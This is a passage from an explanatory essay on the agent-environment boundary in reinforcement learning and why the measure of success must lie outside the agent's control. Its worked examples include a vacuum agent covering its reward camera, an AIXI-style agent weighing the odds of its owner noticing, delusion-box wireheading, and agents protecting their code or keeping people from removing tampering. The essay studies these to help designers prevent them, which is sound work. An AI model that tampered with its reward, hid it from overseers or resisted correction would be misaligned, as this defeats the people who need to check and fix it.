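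Moving the boundary outwards can leave the agent unable to affect part of its performance measure. An agent that only chooses destinations can't brake gently, so its score for passenger comfort would mostly depend on whoever does the driving. In Sutton and Barto's example of a robot arm that has to pick up and place objects with fast, smooth movements, the agent needs to control the motors directly and receive up-to-date readings of the joints' positions and speeds. For a vat of bacteria that produces a chemical, however, the agent can choose target temperatures and stirring rates and leave the heaters and motors to ordinary control systems.

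The boundary has to fall where the agent can reliably control its actions and where those actions affect everything the measure scores. If several boundaries meet both conditions, the agent usually learns most easily with the outermost one, though this also requires the most trust in the machinery inside the boundary.

### What changes when the line moves

In reinforcement learning, the *optimal value function*, Q\*(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Many algorithms estimate it. Q\* takes the state as an input, so it depends on what the designer counts as the state.

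Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns to play video games from the screen and shrinks each image before passing it to a neural network. A designer can treat the shrinking as the agent's first step, which makes the full image the state, or as part of the environment, which makes the small image the state. The program runs the same way under both descriptions, but Q\* is generally different.

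Suppose a driving program has to stop at a red lamp and go at a green one. The two colours are equally common, and the program earns 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. Before choosing, it converts the picture to grey, which makes red and green look the same. If the conversion is part of the agent, the state is the colour picture and the optimal policy earns 1 per lamp. If it is part of the environment, the state is the grey picture and no policy can average more than 0.5. The program averages 0.5 either way, which is optimal under the second description but only half the available reward under the first.

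As Jiang points out, the expected return of a fixed policy from the usual starting conditions doesn't depend on the boundary, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy and averaging the returns. The optimal policy and its expected return do depend on the boundary, so a claim that a program is "near-optimal" is incomplete unless it specifies the boundary. In the lamp example, putting the conversion outside the agent could hide a mistake that the designer could easily fix.

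The choice of boundary also affects what researchers can prove. In Jiang's smallest example, a learner faces two equally common situations, A and B, and has only one possible action, which earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner's only candidate function for predicting the reward gives 0.5 in both.

If a preprocessing step in the environment merges A and B into one state, the prediction is exactly right on average, and the standard theorem guarantees a return of 0.5. If A and B are separate states, the prediction is wrong by 0.5 in each, a mean squared error of 0.25. The version of the theorem that allows for such errors subtracts twice the square root of this number, assuming one action and no sampling error:

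0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5

This guarantee is worthless because the reward is never below 0. Yet the learner, its data and its actual return of 0.5 are the same in both cases.

Jiang shows how to avoid this problem for *Fitted Q-Iteration*, an algorithm that learns from a fixed batch of recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary estimate of each action's value. In each round, it sets a target for every recorded step: the reward plus γ times the previous estimate's highest value for any action in the next state. It then picks the candidate function closest to these targets as its new estimate. After the last round, the program always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

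The usual proof assumes that applying this update exactly, state by state, to any candidate produces another candidate. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a state. Jiang instead requires that, for each candidate, there is another whose average matches the average target on any data the program's possible policies would generate. Fitting by squared error must also be able to identify this other candidate. These conditions involve states and actions only through the numbers the candidates assign to them, and those numbers are the same wherever the boundary lies. In the example with A and B, the prediction of 0.5 has the right average, so the guarantee is 0.5 under both descriptions.

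The new guarantee compares the program with the policy derived from a valid candidate function, rather than with the best possible policy. Jiang doesn't propose abandoning the older kind of analysis, which makes stronger assumptions and is mathematically easier. But he proves that one of those assumptions, that the candidates include Q\*, can't in general be verified from ordinary data, because checking it would require returning to the same state many times.

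A mismatch between boundaries can also cause practical problems when one program learns by imitating another. Some planning programs for video games save and restore the game's entire memory, including the state of its random-number generator, so nothing in the game is random to them. Jiang proves that an optimal policy based on this much information can be useless as a model for a program that has less. Suppose a game hides 1 point behind the left or right door at random, and always puts 0.8 points behind the middle door. The planner can determine where the 1 point is, so it never opens the middle door. A program that observes only the doors and imitates the planner will open left and right equally often and average 0.5 points, although it would earn 0.8 by always opening the middle door.

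### Nested and moving boundaries

A complicated robot can contain several agents, each with its own boundary. Sutton and Barto describe a high-level agent whose decisions form part of the state of a lower-level agent that carries them out. In a taxi, one agent might choose the route while another controls steering and speed. When the route agent decides to turn left at the next junction, the decision becomes part of the driving agent's state, along with the colour of the traffic light. The driving agent has to take both as given. The driving agent and the engine are both part of the route agent's environment.

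The same applies to agents in separate machines. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that each agent divides the world in its own way and that other agents belong to its environment. When two taxis meet at a junction, each is part of the other's environment.

This complicates learning, because an environment that contains other learners changes as they learn. If the driving agent learns to turn left more quickly, the route agent's estimates of journey times will be out of date, although the roads haven't changed. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) examines how this affects skills that carry over from one attempt to the next. In an unchanging world, all successful attempts at a task can share a core of states and actions, which the agent can reuse. Once other agents are also learning, the boundary drifts and the core may be lost. A designer can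 let only one agent learn at a time, or draw one boundary around both and train them as a single agent.

Even a single agent's boundary can move. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. A learner driver works the pedals and watches the speed change, while an experienced driver simply decides to drive at 30 miles an hour, so the speed has become almost an action. But by Sutton and Barto's rule, speed counts as an action only if the driver has absolute control over it, and the driver doesn't, because ice on the road can take that control away.

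Things outside the boundary can also serve some of the agent's functions, such as memory. In slides on *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin (2026) reports evidence that reinforcement-learning agents can use their surroundings as memory in tasks that involve moving through space, and that this need not be intentional. Limiting an agent's internal memory therefore doesn't necessarily limit how much it can keep track of.

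### Whether the line is found or chosen

So far, the designer has drawn the boundary to suit a task. A separate question is whether the world already contains agents with boundaries that an observer could discover. Reinforcement learning's definitions don't settle this, because the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent, as Abel and colleagues observed in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.

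The usual mathematical definitions of agent and environment are symmetric. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function from histories to actions, and an environment as a function from histories to observations. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" therefore swaps the agents and environments too. Finding the agents in a system requires another test.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Its simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Choosing right gets the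 cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3.

An experimenter now changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse a chance to learn this. If the mouse switches to choosing left, it passes the test. The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants by making its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

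A rock that happens to block a pipe because it is the right size fails the test, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat fails too, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that a policy learned by reinforcement is usually not an agent once it stops learning, but the training process that produced it is.

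The three-line vacuum program also fails the test of Kenton and colleagues, since it would keep sucking even if sucking spread dirt. It is still an agent in Russell and Norvig's sense, because it selects the actions. Their definition identifies what is acting, while the test identifies the source of the goal-seeking, which for simple systems is often the designer or the training. A language model that has finished training is a less clear case, because it may well act differently if it is told in its instructions that a command now has a different effect.

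Where the boundary falls can depend on how detailed the model is. In an *actor-critic* system, the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. A detailed model contains two agents, since the critic adapts to make its estimates accurate and the actor adapts to those estimates. A coarser model contains a single agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models but reject one in which only the critic is an agent. That model implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world or its reward, although the system as a whole is trying to influence both. Drawing the boundary around the critic alone would therefore make the system look safer than it is.

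The procedure provably gives the right answer under a list of assumptions, but can fail when they don't hold. For instance, if a human and a robot share the same goal, it wrongly attributes all their decisions to one agent. It also requires someone to label certain variables as *mechanisms*, which determine how the other variables behave. One example is the probability of slipping on the ice.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object to this requirement in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* because a researcher can model essentially the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent only in the model that includes them. They instead measure how much better an observer can predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it acts at random. When the cheese is equally likely to be on either side and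 the mouse can see it, a mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

This measure needs no mechanism labels and allows for degrees of goal-directedness, but MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that it depends heavily on which variables the observer includes. If the observer allows a wide enough range of goals, any system that never acts randomly gets the maximum score for "pursuing" its own actions. But a system that pursues something nobody thought to measure can score misleadingly low.

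Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test can avoid this kind of dependence. They start from four conditions for being an agent: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. In their view, an observer can check each condition only after making some prior choice:

- **Boundary.** They borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick can be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity.
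- **Source of action.** The answer depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model. Here they cite Kenton and colleagues.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. The observer needs some principle for ruling out empty goals like this one.
- **Adaptation.** A policy that gives different actions in different states adapts in one sense, but in another sense it is a single fixed rule.

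Both groups agree that an observer has to choose a set of variables before looking for agents. Kenton and colleagues already said in 2022 that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables are in the model. In *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) say that their method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

Abel and colleagues go further and call these choices arbitrary, but their argument doesn't establish this. They acknowledge that it is philosophical and not a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose well. The test of Kenton and colleagues can have a definite answer once someone has fixed the variables, just as a passenger walking along a train may have a measurable speed of 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the track. Some sets of variables are also better than others.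 Kenton and colleagues advise using only variables that an experimenter knows how to measure and change, and the actor-critic example shows that a badly chosen model can lead to false conclusions about what a system will do.

Experiments can also help with the choice. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, 2026) presents a method for finding out which features of the state an agent's actions affect. The method sets the actions experimentally and uses a statistical test to compare the results, because observation alone can't distinguish features that an action causes to change from those that merely vary with it. For example, a taxi that turns on its wipers in the rain will record slow traffic whenever the wipers are on. If it turned them on at random, it would find that they affected the view through the windscreen but not the traffic.

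This kind of experiment identifies what an agent can influence, including things it does not control absolutely. It would identify the can-collecting robot's battery, because searching drains the battery, even though it is part of the environment. A designer could also use the experiment to discover that a taxi's software can write to the trip log that determines its reward.

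## Why the measure must be outside the agent's control

If a taxi's software can write to the trip log that determines its reward, it can earn the reward for a trip without carrying a passenger. Both textbooks define the measure of success as outside the agent's control, which is meant to prevent this.

### Marking one's own work

In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig measure performance by the state of the environment, not of the agent, because an agent judged by its own opinion of its performance could become perfectly rational by deluding itself. They compare this to sour grapes, as when someone who fails to win a Nobel Prize decides they never wanted one.

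A vacuum cleaner could run one line of code that stores the statement "both squares are clean" and never checks it. If the performance measure were based on this stored statement, the program would be rational even when the floor was filthy.

A 2015 draft of the second edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar reason for putting the source of reward outside the agent, which is that an agent should have only imperfect control over its ultimate goal. It can choose its actions at will, but it shouldn't be able to "simply decree that the reward has been received".

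The published 2018 edition drops this passage from its section on goals and rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* keeps only the draft's shorter reason, that the reward computation defines the agent's task. The two reasons are compatible, but the draft makes it clearer that the agent should have some control over its reward.

### A score that the agent can set

An agent with complete control over its score provably has no real task. Suppose the vacuum cleaner receives a reward between 0 and 2 at each of 1,000 steps, so no policy can earn more than 2,000. Suppose also that it can always take an action called *decree*, which sets the reward for that step to 2 regardless of the state of the world.

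Let e stand for one way the world might be, including where the dirt is and whether sucking works. Let V(π, e) be the return of policy π in that world. Then for every π and every e:

V(always decree, e) = 2,000 ≥ V(π, e)

Since this holds in each possible world, it also holds on average over them, whatever probability the agent gives to each. Always decreeing is therefore optimal whatever state the room is in and whatever the agent believes about it. The agent also gains nothing by looking at the floor, because no observation could lead it to a higher return.

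The proof doesn't show that every optimal agent ignores the world. If both squares start clean and stay clean, an agent that never decrees can also earn 2,000, but it has no reason to prefer that policy to decreeing.

The result is even less useful if the agent can decree its reward and do something else in the same step. Every policy that always decrees then earns 2,000, so the reward no longer favours cleaning over dumping dirt or knocking over the furniture.

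### Control and influence

A designer can't solve this problem by removing the agent's influence over its reward. If a coin toss sets the reward and the cleaner can't affect the coin, every policy has the same expected return. Every policy is therefore optimal, just as when the cleaner can decree its reward while acting.

A reward defines a task only if the agent's actions affect it through the part of the world the designer cares about. Suppose a ceiling camera counts the clean squares after each step, and the cleaner receives this number as its reward. The designer intends the cleaner to increase the reward by sucking up dirt, which changes the floor and therefore the picture. But if the cleaner puts a photograph of a clean room over the lens, it changes the picture, and so the reward, without changing the floor.

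Covering the camera with a photograph is a form of *tampering*, which means raising the reward by changing the reward process. The cleaner can't simply decree a higher reward, because it has to reach the lens and the photograph might fall off. The camera is still outside the agent under Sutton and Barto's rule, since the cleaner can't change it arbitrarily.

The formal boundary therefore does not prevent tampering. In the function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state and reward, "the camera is covered" is part of the state. Covering the camera is an action that leads to that state, just as sucking up dirt leads to a clean square. A program that solves this decision problem has no information about which route to a high reward the designer intended.

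*Finite Markov Decision Processes* requires the reward computation to be beyond the agent's arbitrary control, and the physical system has to meet that condition. Drawing a camera outside the agent in a diagram doesn't make the lens harder for the agent to reach. Even a system that meets the condition may allow the agent to break a sensor through its ordinary actions on the environment.

### The covered camera

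Whether the cleaner gains by covering the camera depends on how long covering it takes and how much the cleaner could earn by cleaning. Suppose again that both squares start dirty, the cleaner starts on square A, and clean squares stay clean. Cleaning the room then takes three steps and earns 1,998.

If a cleaner that maximises its reward can cover the camera in one step, it does so at step 1 and receives a reward of 2 after every step. Its total reward is 2,000, but its true score is 0 because it never cleans the floor. It therefore leaves the whole room dirty to gain 2 points.

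If covering the camera takes two steps, the cleaner receives nothing after step 1 and 2 after each of the remaining 999 steps. Its total reward is 1,998, the same as for cleaning. If covering takes three steps, the total falls to 1,996, so cleaning gives more reward. If covering takes k steps and the cleaner starts immediately, its total reward is 2,000 − 2(k − 1).

In this example, a designer could prevent tampering by making it slightly slower than the job. This works only because the cleaner can finish the job and earn the maximum reward from then on, so the result changes if the dirt comes back.

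Suppose one unit of dirt lands on each square at the start of steps 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 990. After each fall, the cleaner needs three steps to clean both squares again and loses 2 points in that time. The 99 falls reduce the reward for honest cleaning by 198 points, to 1,800.

The cleaner now gets the most reward by cleaning the room once and then covering the camera, even if covering it takes three steps. It cleans during steps 1 to 3, covers the lens during steps 4 to 6 and does nothing afterwards. The camera never registers the dirt that lands at step 10, so the reward is 1,998. The true score is 16, all of it from the first nine steps.

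| | Reward from the camera | True score |
|---|---|---|
| **Dirt never returns** | | |
| Clean the room | 1,998 | 1,998 |
| Cover the camera in one step | 2,000 | 0 |
| Cover the camera in two steps | 1,998 | 0 |
| Cover the camera in three steps | 1,996 | 0 |
| **Dirt returns every ten steps** | | |
| Keep cleaning | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Clean once, then cover the camera in three steps | 1,998 | 16 |

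Tampering can raise the cleaner's reward by at most the difference between the maximum reward and what it can earn by cleaning. That difference is 2 points when the dirt never returns and 200 when it does. Recurring dirt also leaves the cleaner spare steps between falls, which it can use to tamper with the camera without neglecting the floor. Few real jobs let an agent earn the maximum reward at every moment, so the case with recurring dirt is probably more realistic.

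By Russell and Norvig's standard, the cleaner that covers the camera has failed. An outside judge who looks at the floor will give it 0 or 16 points, whatever the camera shows. The performance measure is still correct, but the reward process no longer transmits it to the agent.

### AIXI

The cleaner in this example knows what covering the camera will do. An agent that has to learn about its environment might never find out, so the argument also has to cover agents that learn. *AIXI* is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that starts with no specific knowledge of its environment and learns to maximise its reward. Hutter developed the model and reviews the work on it in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). No computer can run AIXI exactly, but an approximation learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

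AIXI acts in cycles numbered from 1 to m. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. It chooses the action by this rule:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each "max" and "Σ" show what AIXI maximises or sums over. The rule is easiest to follow from right to left:

- Each q is a computer program that might be the environment. The last sum includes only programs that produce the given observations and rewards in response to AIXI's actions, so a program drops out once it contradicts what AIXI has seen.
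- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. Shorter programs count for more, and each extra bit halves the weight. A program that is 10 bits longer than another has 1/1,024 of its weight.
- The square brackets contain the total reward from the present cycle to the last.
- The alternating sums and maximisations average over what the environment might do, and assume that AIXI will choose the best action at each later cycle.

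AIXI weights every computable explanation of its experience, giving simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. This rule contains no term for the state of the floor, so a clean floor affects its choice of action only if it leads to reward.

Suppose AIXI controls the vacuum cleaner in the room where dirt returns. Its rewards could come from a program that gives a point for each clean square on the floor or from one that gives a point for each clean square in the camera's picture. The two programs produce the same rewards until something blocks the camera, so until then AIXI can't reject either.

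It can tell them apart by covering the camera between falls of dirt. If the floor program is correct, this costs nothing, because the cleaner has no dirt to clean in steps 4 to 6 and can still earn 1,800. If the picture program is correct, AIXI can earn 1,998. Let p be the probability it gives to the picture program, and ignore all other explanations. The expected reward from trying is then

1,800(1 − p) + 1,998p = 1,800 + 198p

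This is more than 1,800 for any p above 0. Even if AIXI thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the picture determines its reward, it gains about 2 points on average by covering the lens. After the next fall of dirt, it can find out whether the picture determines its reward by cleaning one square and checking whether the reward is 1 or 2.

The argument assumes that AIXI plans well, that it considers the picture program and that the experiment is safe. The last assumption can fail. Suppose the owner has a 5 percent chance of noticing the cover as soon as it is in place, and will then switch the cleaner off for good. By the end of step 6 the cleaner has earned only 10 points, so it risks losing 1,790. Covering the camera is now worthwhile only if p is above about 0.48. If the owner has a 10 percent chance of noticing, it isn't worthwhile at any p.

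A small chance of discovery is enough to deter the cleaner because it can already earn 90 percent of the maximum honestly. An agent doing badly at its job would have less to lose. The calculation also assumes that the risk from the owner is fixed, but an agent that can influence the owner might be able to reduce it. Hutter asks whether AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward.

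*Delusion Box* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued before 2011 that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Users could not then train it by rewarding the behaviour they wanted. *AIXIjs* (2017), a description of a software demonstration of AIXI and related agents, calls taking over the reward signal *wireheading* and says it is almost by definition the most rational behaviour for an agent that maximises reward. The word comes from experiments in which rats neglected to eat so they could keep activating a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

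Hutter was less sure. He compared hacking the reward system to taking drugs and thought AIXI would probably not do it, because an early death would reduce its long-term reward. But he also referred readers to a paper by Ring and Orseau that reached a different conclusion. His reason applies only to tampering that endangers the agent, so it doesn't rule out a cleaner covering a camera, since the cleaner can still recharge its battery.

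### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what different ideal agents would do if they could control their own inputs. They imagined a *delusion box* between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent can give the box a program that changes the agent's next observation. The box initially passes every observation through unchanged, and the agent can leave it that way.

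They considered four agents. All of them plan in roughly the same way as AIXI, but they maximise different things:

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its observations | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal as soon as possible, as judged from its observations | Produces the observations that count as success |
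| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Replaces its observations with a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments it can rule out | Does not use the box consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, the argument compares two values. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. P is the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and r̄ is the average reward it expects without using the box. The value per step is then

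- with the box: at least P × 1
- without the box: at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1

The second line generously assumes that the agent will earn the maximum reward honestly if there is no box. Using the box is still better when P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that averages half the maximum reward will use the box by the time it is 67 percent sure that the box exists. The honest vacuum cleaner in the room where dirt returns earns 1,800 out of 2,000, or 0.9 of the maximum, so its threshold is about 91 percent. These thresholds are upper limits. An agent that can try the box and go back to its job may do so when it is much less sure that the box exists, as AIXI did with the camera.

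The goal-seeking agent receives its value only once, and that value halves with each step of delay. Suppose its goal is to see two clean squares in the camera's picture. Cleaning the floor takes three steps, but the box can produce the picture in one. By Ring and Orseau's argument, the agent will use the box by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 2^(1−3), or 25 percent. This agent receives no reward from outside, and the designer has written the goal into its utility function. It still deludes itself, because the function depends on what the agent observes instead of the state of the floor.

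The prediction-seeking agent has the simplest strategy. It will sometimes predict the real world incorrectly, but it can set the box to show the same image forever and then predict every observation correctly.

The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite preference. It wants observations that it can't predict, because these rule out more of the environments it has considered. It already knows what it told the box to produce, so the box can't teach it much about the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that an agent of this type may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But resisting the box doesn't make the agent useful for other goals, such as cleaning a floor. Hibbard points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) that the agent's utility function is very specialised, and looks for a solution that would work for a variety of goals.

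Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems with proofs. Hibbard also notes that the arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. The inequality for the reinforcement-learning agent is sound, but it assumes that the agent has explored enough to become nearly certain that the box exists. An agent that stops exploring too early might never discover it. The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent is also weaker than the table's summary suggests, because it covers only a version that already knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau expect a learning version to behave the same way.

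### After the agent has its reward

Reward is only one part of each observation, so the reinforcement-learning agent can set it to 1, leave the rest unaltered, and still see and plan. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace their observations of the world, which makes them worse at noticing danger.

An agent that receives the maximum reward at every step can still lose it if the environment rewrites the agent's code, a possibility Ring and Orseau consider in the second part of their paper. In one simplified case, the code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always sets the box's output to 0. The agent receives the maximum reward exactly as long as its original code survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

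AIXI's rule doesn't account for the possibility that the environment could alter AIXI, so this result requires the extended model. But even an agent whose code nobody can change has a reason to protect the source of its reward. For example, a cleaner that has covered the camera gets more reward if it keeps people from removing the cover.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, review the argument that agents like AIXI would seek arbitrary power, including power over people, to control their own reward. They then present an agent that is meant to have no such incentive. It learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor would, while relying on the mentor less and less often. Under a formal assumption, which they examine experimentally, the agent eventually learns that intervening in the outside world will not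 affect its reward, so it has no incentive to change anything there.

This approach removes the unwanted route between the agent and its reward instead of relying on the agent to ignore it. The agent can still maximise reward, but taking control of things outside wouldn't help it do so. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee holds only if their assumption is true and outside events can't affect the reward. The approach wouldn't help with the vacuum cleaner's camera, which is inside the room where the cleaner works.

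### Rewards inside the agent

Many reinforcement-learning systems calculate their own rewards, which seems to contradict the rule that reward comes from outside the agent. Sorg and colleagues' simulated bird, for example, received a bonus for actions it hadn't tried recently. Researchers often call rewards for novelty or learning *intrinsic motivation*, because they don't depend on completing a task set from outside.

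Sutton and Barto say in their draft that an agent may define internal rewards for itself, and that many methods do this. Their rule applies to the agent's ultimate goal. The bird's ultimate goal was to eat worms, and it couldn't change the experimenters' count of worms by changing its bonus. The bird couldn't change the bonus at will either, because a fixed formula set it based on which actions the bird had taken.

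The delusion box also shows that the safety of an internal reward depends on what it rewards. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents both calculate their own utility, but the box helps only the prediction-seeking agent. A reward for accurate predictions can thus encourage an agent to hide from the world, while a reward for learning can encourage it to explore.

A more fundamental objection is that the agent always has to calculate its own reward. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* argues that no animal has direct access to its environment. A brain receives electrical signals, from which it has to infer what is outside and construct the colours it sees. The essay concludes that an agent must likewise infer its rewards from changes in the world, so the reward mechanism should be part of the agent.

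Some of this disagreement is about the word "agent". Sutton and Barto accept that animals calculate rewards inside their bodies, using sensors for food, hunger, pain and pleasure. But by their rule, those sensors belong to the environment of whatever chooses the actions. A hungry person can decide whether to eat but can't decide to feel full, so their hunger counts as outside the decision-maker even though it is inside the person.

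The essay's proposal changes the design if it means moving the calculation into the program that chooses actions. Suppose the vacuum cleaner carries its own software for counting clean squares in the camera's picture. If the cleaner can edit the count, it can set its own reward. The count stays outside its control only if the cleaner can't edit it, even though the software is in the same machine. In either case, the cleaner can earn 2,000 by covering the lens at step 1, because the software can only count what is in the picture.

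The objection is right that the source of a reward's information matters as much as where the calculation takes place. A reward based directly on the camera's picture gives the cleaner a reason to change the picture. Hibbard proposes calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead, so that a covered camera would not count as a clean floor. Having the agent do the calculation isn't enough, since the goal-seeking agent also calculated its own success and still used the delusion box.

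### Whether training produces an agent that seeks reward

AIXI and the delusion box concern agents that choose actions because they expect those actions to bring reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that training a system with reward need not produce an agent of this kind. Training uses reward to change the system, but the resulting system may not represent reward or pursue it.

*Policy-gradient* methods, a common family of training algorithms, show how this can happen. After an attempt at a task, a simple version changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by

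Δθ = α(G − b)∇ log π(a | s)

for each action it took. Here G is the return and b is a baseline, such as the average return of recent attempts. The last term is the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely in state s, and α sets the size of the change. If the return was above the baseline, the algorithm makes the actions in that attempt more likely. If it was below, the algorithm makes them less likely. The policy itself needn't receive the reward as an input or predict it.

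Suppose a designer trains the vacuum cleaner this way in the room where dirt returns. It learns to clean well, earning 1,800 per attempt. It never covers the camera during training, so the algorithm never makes covering more likely. The finished policy might amount to "suck if the square is dirty, otherwise check the other one", and it would keep cleaning even if someone left a photograph next to the lens. AIXI would calculate that it could gain by using the photograph, but this policy makes no such calculation.

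If the cleaner accidentally covers the camera once during training, however, that attempt might earn 1,998, which is 198 above the baseline. The algorithm will then make every action in that attempt more likely, including covering the camera. If the cleaner covers the camera often enough, the baseline will rise towards 1,998, and cleaning with the camera uncovered will score below average. Training can thus produce a policy that tampers with the camera even though reward was never its goal.

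Turner's point implies that the reward used to train a system is not a safe guide to the system's goals. Sutton and Barto write that "the agent always learns to maximize its reward", but this describes the method's aim, not a guaranteed result.

The objection is weaker for some other algorithms. A program that learns a model of its environment and searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward chooses actions for their reward. If its model correctly predicts the effect of covering the camera, the search may find that plan before the program has tried it. General claims about the goals of "reinforcement-learning agents" are therefore unreliable, because the term covers both this program and the cleaner with a learned habit. Better exploration also makes an agent more likely to discover tampering during training, and designers generally want exploration because it improves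 performance on the intended task.

Even if training never produces an agent that seeks reward for its own sake, the designer still has to keep the score out of the agent's direct control. Suppose an untrained cleaner chooses at random among moving left, moving right, sucking, doing nothing and setting its own reward. It will set its own reward at least once in ten steps about 89 percent of the time, and the training algorithm will quickly make that action more likely. If tampering instead requires one particular sequence of ten actions, random choice will produce it about once in 10 million attempts. A policy trained by trial and error might never discover that sequence, but a program that plans ahead could find it without relying on chance.

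## Tracing whether an agent can gain by changing its own reward

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a system with no opportunity to tamper with its rewards during training might later work out what mechanism produced them, and behave very differently once it could take control of that mechanism. So besides watching the agent in training, the designer has to work out in advance which parts of the reward process the agent could gain by changing.

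### Listing the parts

The check starts with a list of everything that helps to turn events into reward. When a trainer rewards a bear with fish, the list may have only one item, the person handing over the fish. Software usually has more. Suppose a taxi receives a reward of 1 for each completed trip:

| Part of the process | In the taxi | How the taxi's actions might reach it |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | Where the passenger is | Driving the passenger to the destination |
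| Sensors | Satellite positioning, a door sensor | Stopping where the positioning gives a false reading |
| Reward code | The program that decides whether a trip is complete | Writing to the program's file |
| Parameters | The reward per trip, and how close to the destination counts as arriving | Writing to the settings file |
| People | Staff who correct the settings after complaints | Deleting complaints |
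| Stored reward | The trip log | Writing to the log |

Only the first row is a route the designer wants the taxi to use. The agent can gain by tampering with any of the other parts only if its actions can change that part and the change affects the reward, so the designer checks both conditions for each one. The parts also affect each other. For example, a deleted complaint leaves a setting uncorrected, which changes what the code counts as a trip. A diagram helps to keep track of these chains.

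### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of decisions, chance events and utilities that shows which variables an agent could gain by influencing. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, set out the theory for a single decision. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to a user and tries to get as many clicks as possible. A designer can draw its diagram in five steps:

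1. Draw a square *decision node* for what the agent chooses, here the posts.
2. Draw a diamond *utility node* for what the agent maximises, here the clicks.
3. Draw a round *chance node* for everything else that matters. Here these are the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after seeing the posts.
4. Draw a solid arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The posts affect the later opinions and the clicks, and the later opinions also affect the clicks.
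5. Draw a dotted arrow, called an *information link*, into the decision from everything the agent knows when it chooses. The recommender knows its model of the user but not the user's actual opinions.

The arrows must not form a loop. The designer follows them forward from the decision. The agent can gain reward by changing a variable X only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility. The user's later opinions lie on such a path, so the recommender might gain by changing them. The user's original opinions don't, because no arrow leads to them from the posts.

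*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), an earlier version of the theory, counted an incentive for every variable the agent would benefit from being able to set, including the original opinions. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objected that this overstated the agent's incentives by including things the agent could not bring about.

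The later definition compares two expected utilities. Let d be a possible decision and X_d the value X would have if the agent chose d. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy and some d,

E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

given what the agent observes. In the first term the agent's actual decision stays the same, and only its effect on X changes.

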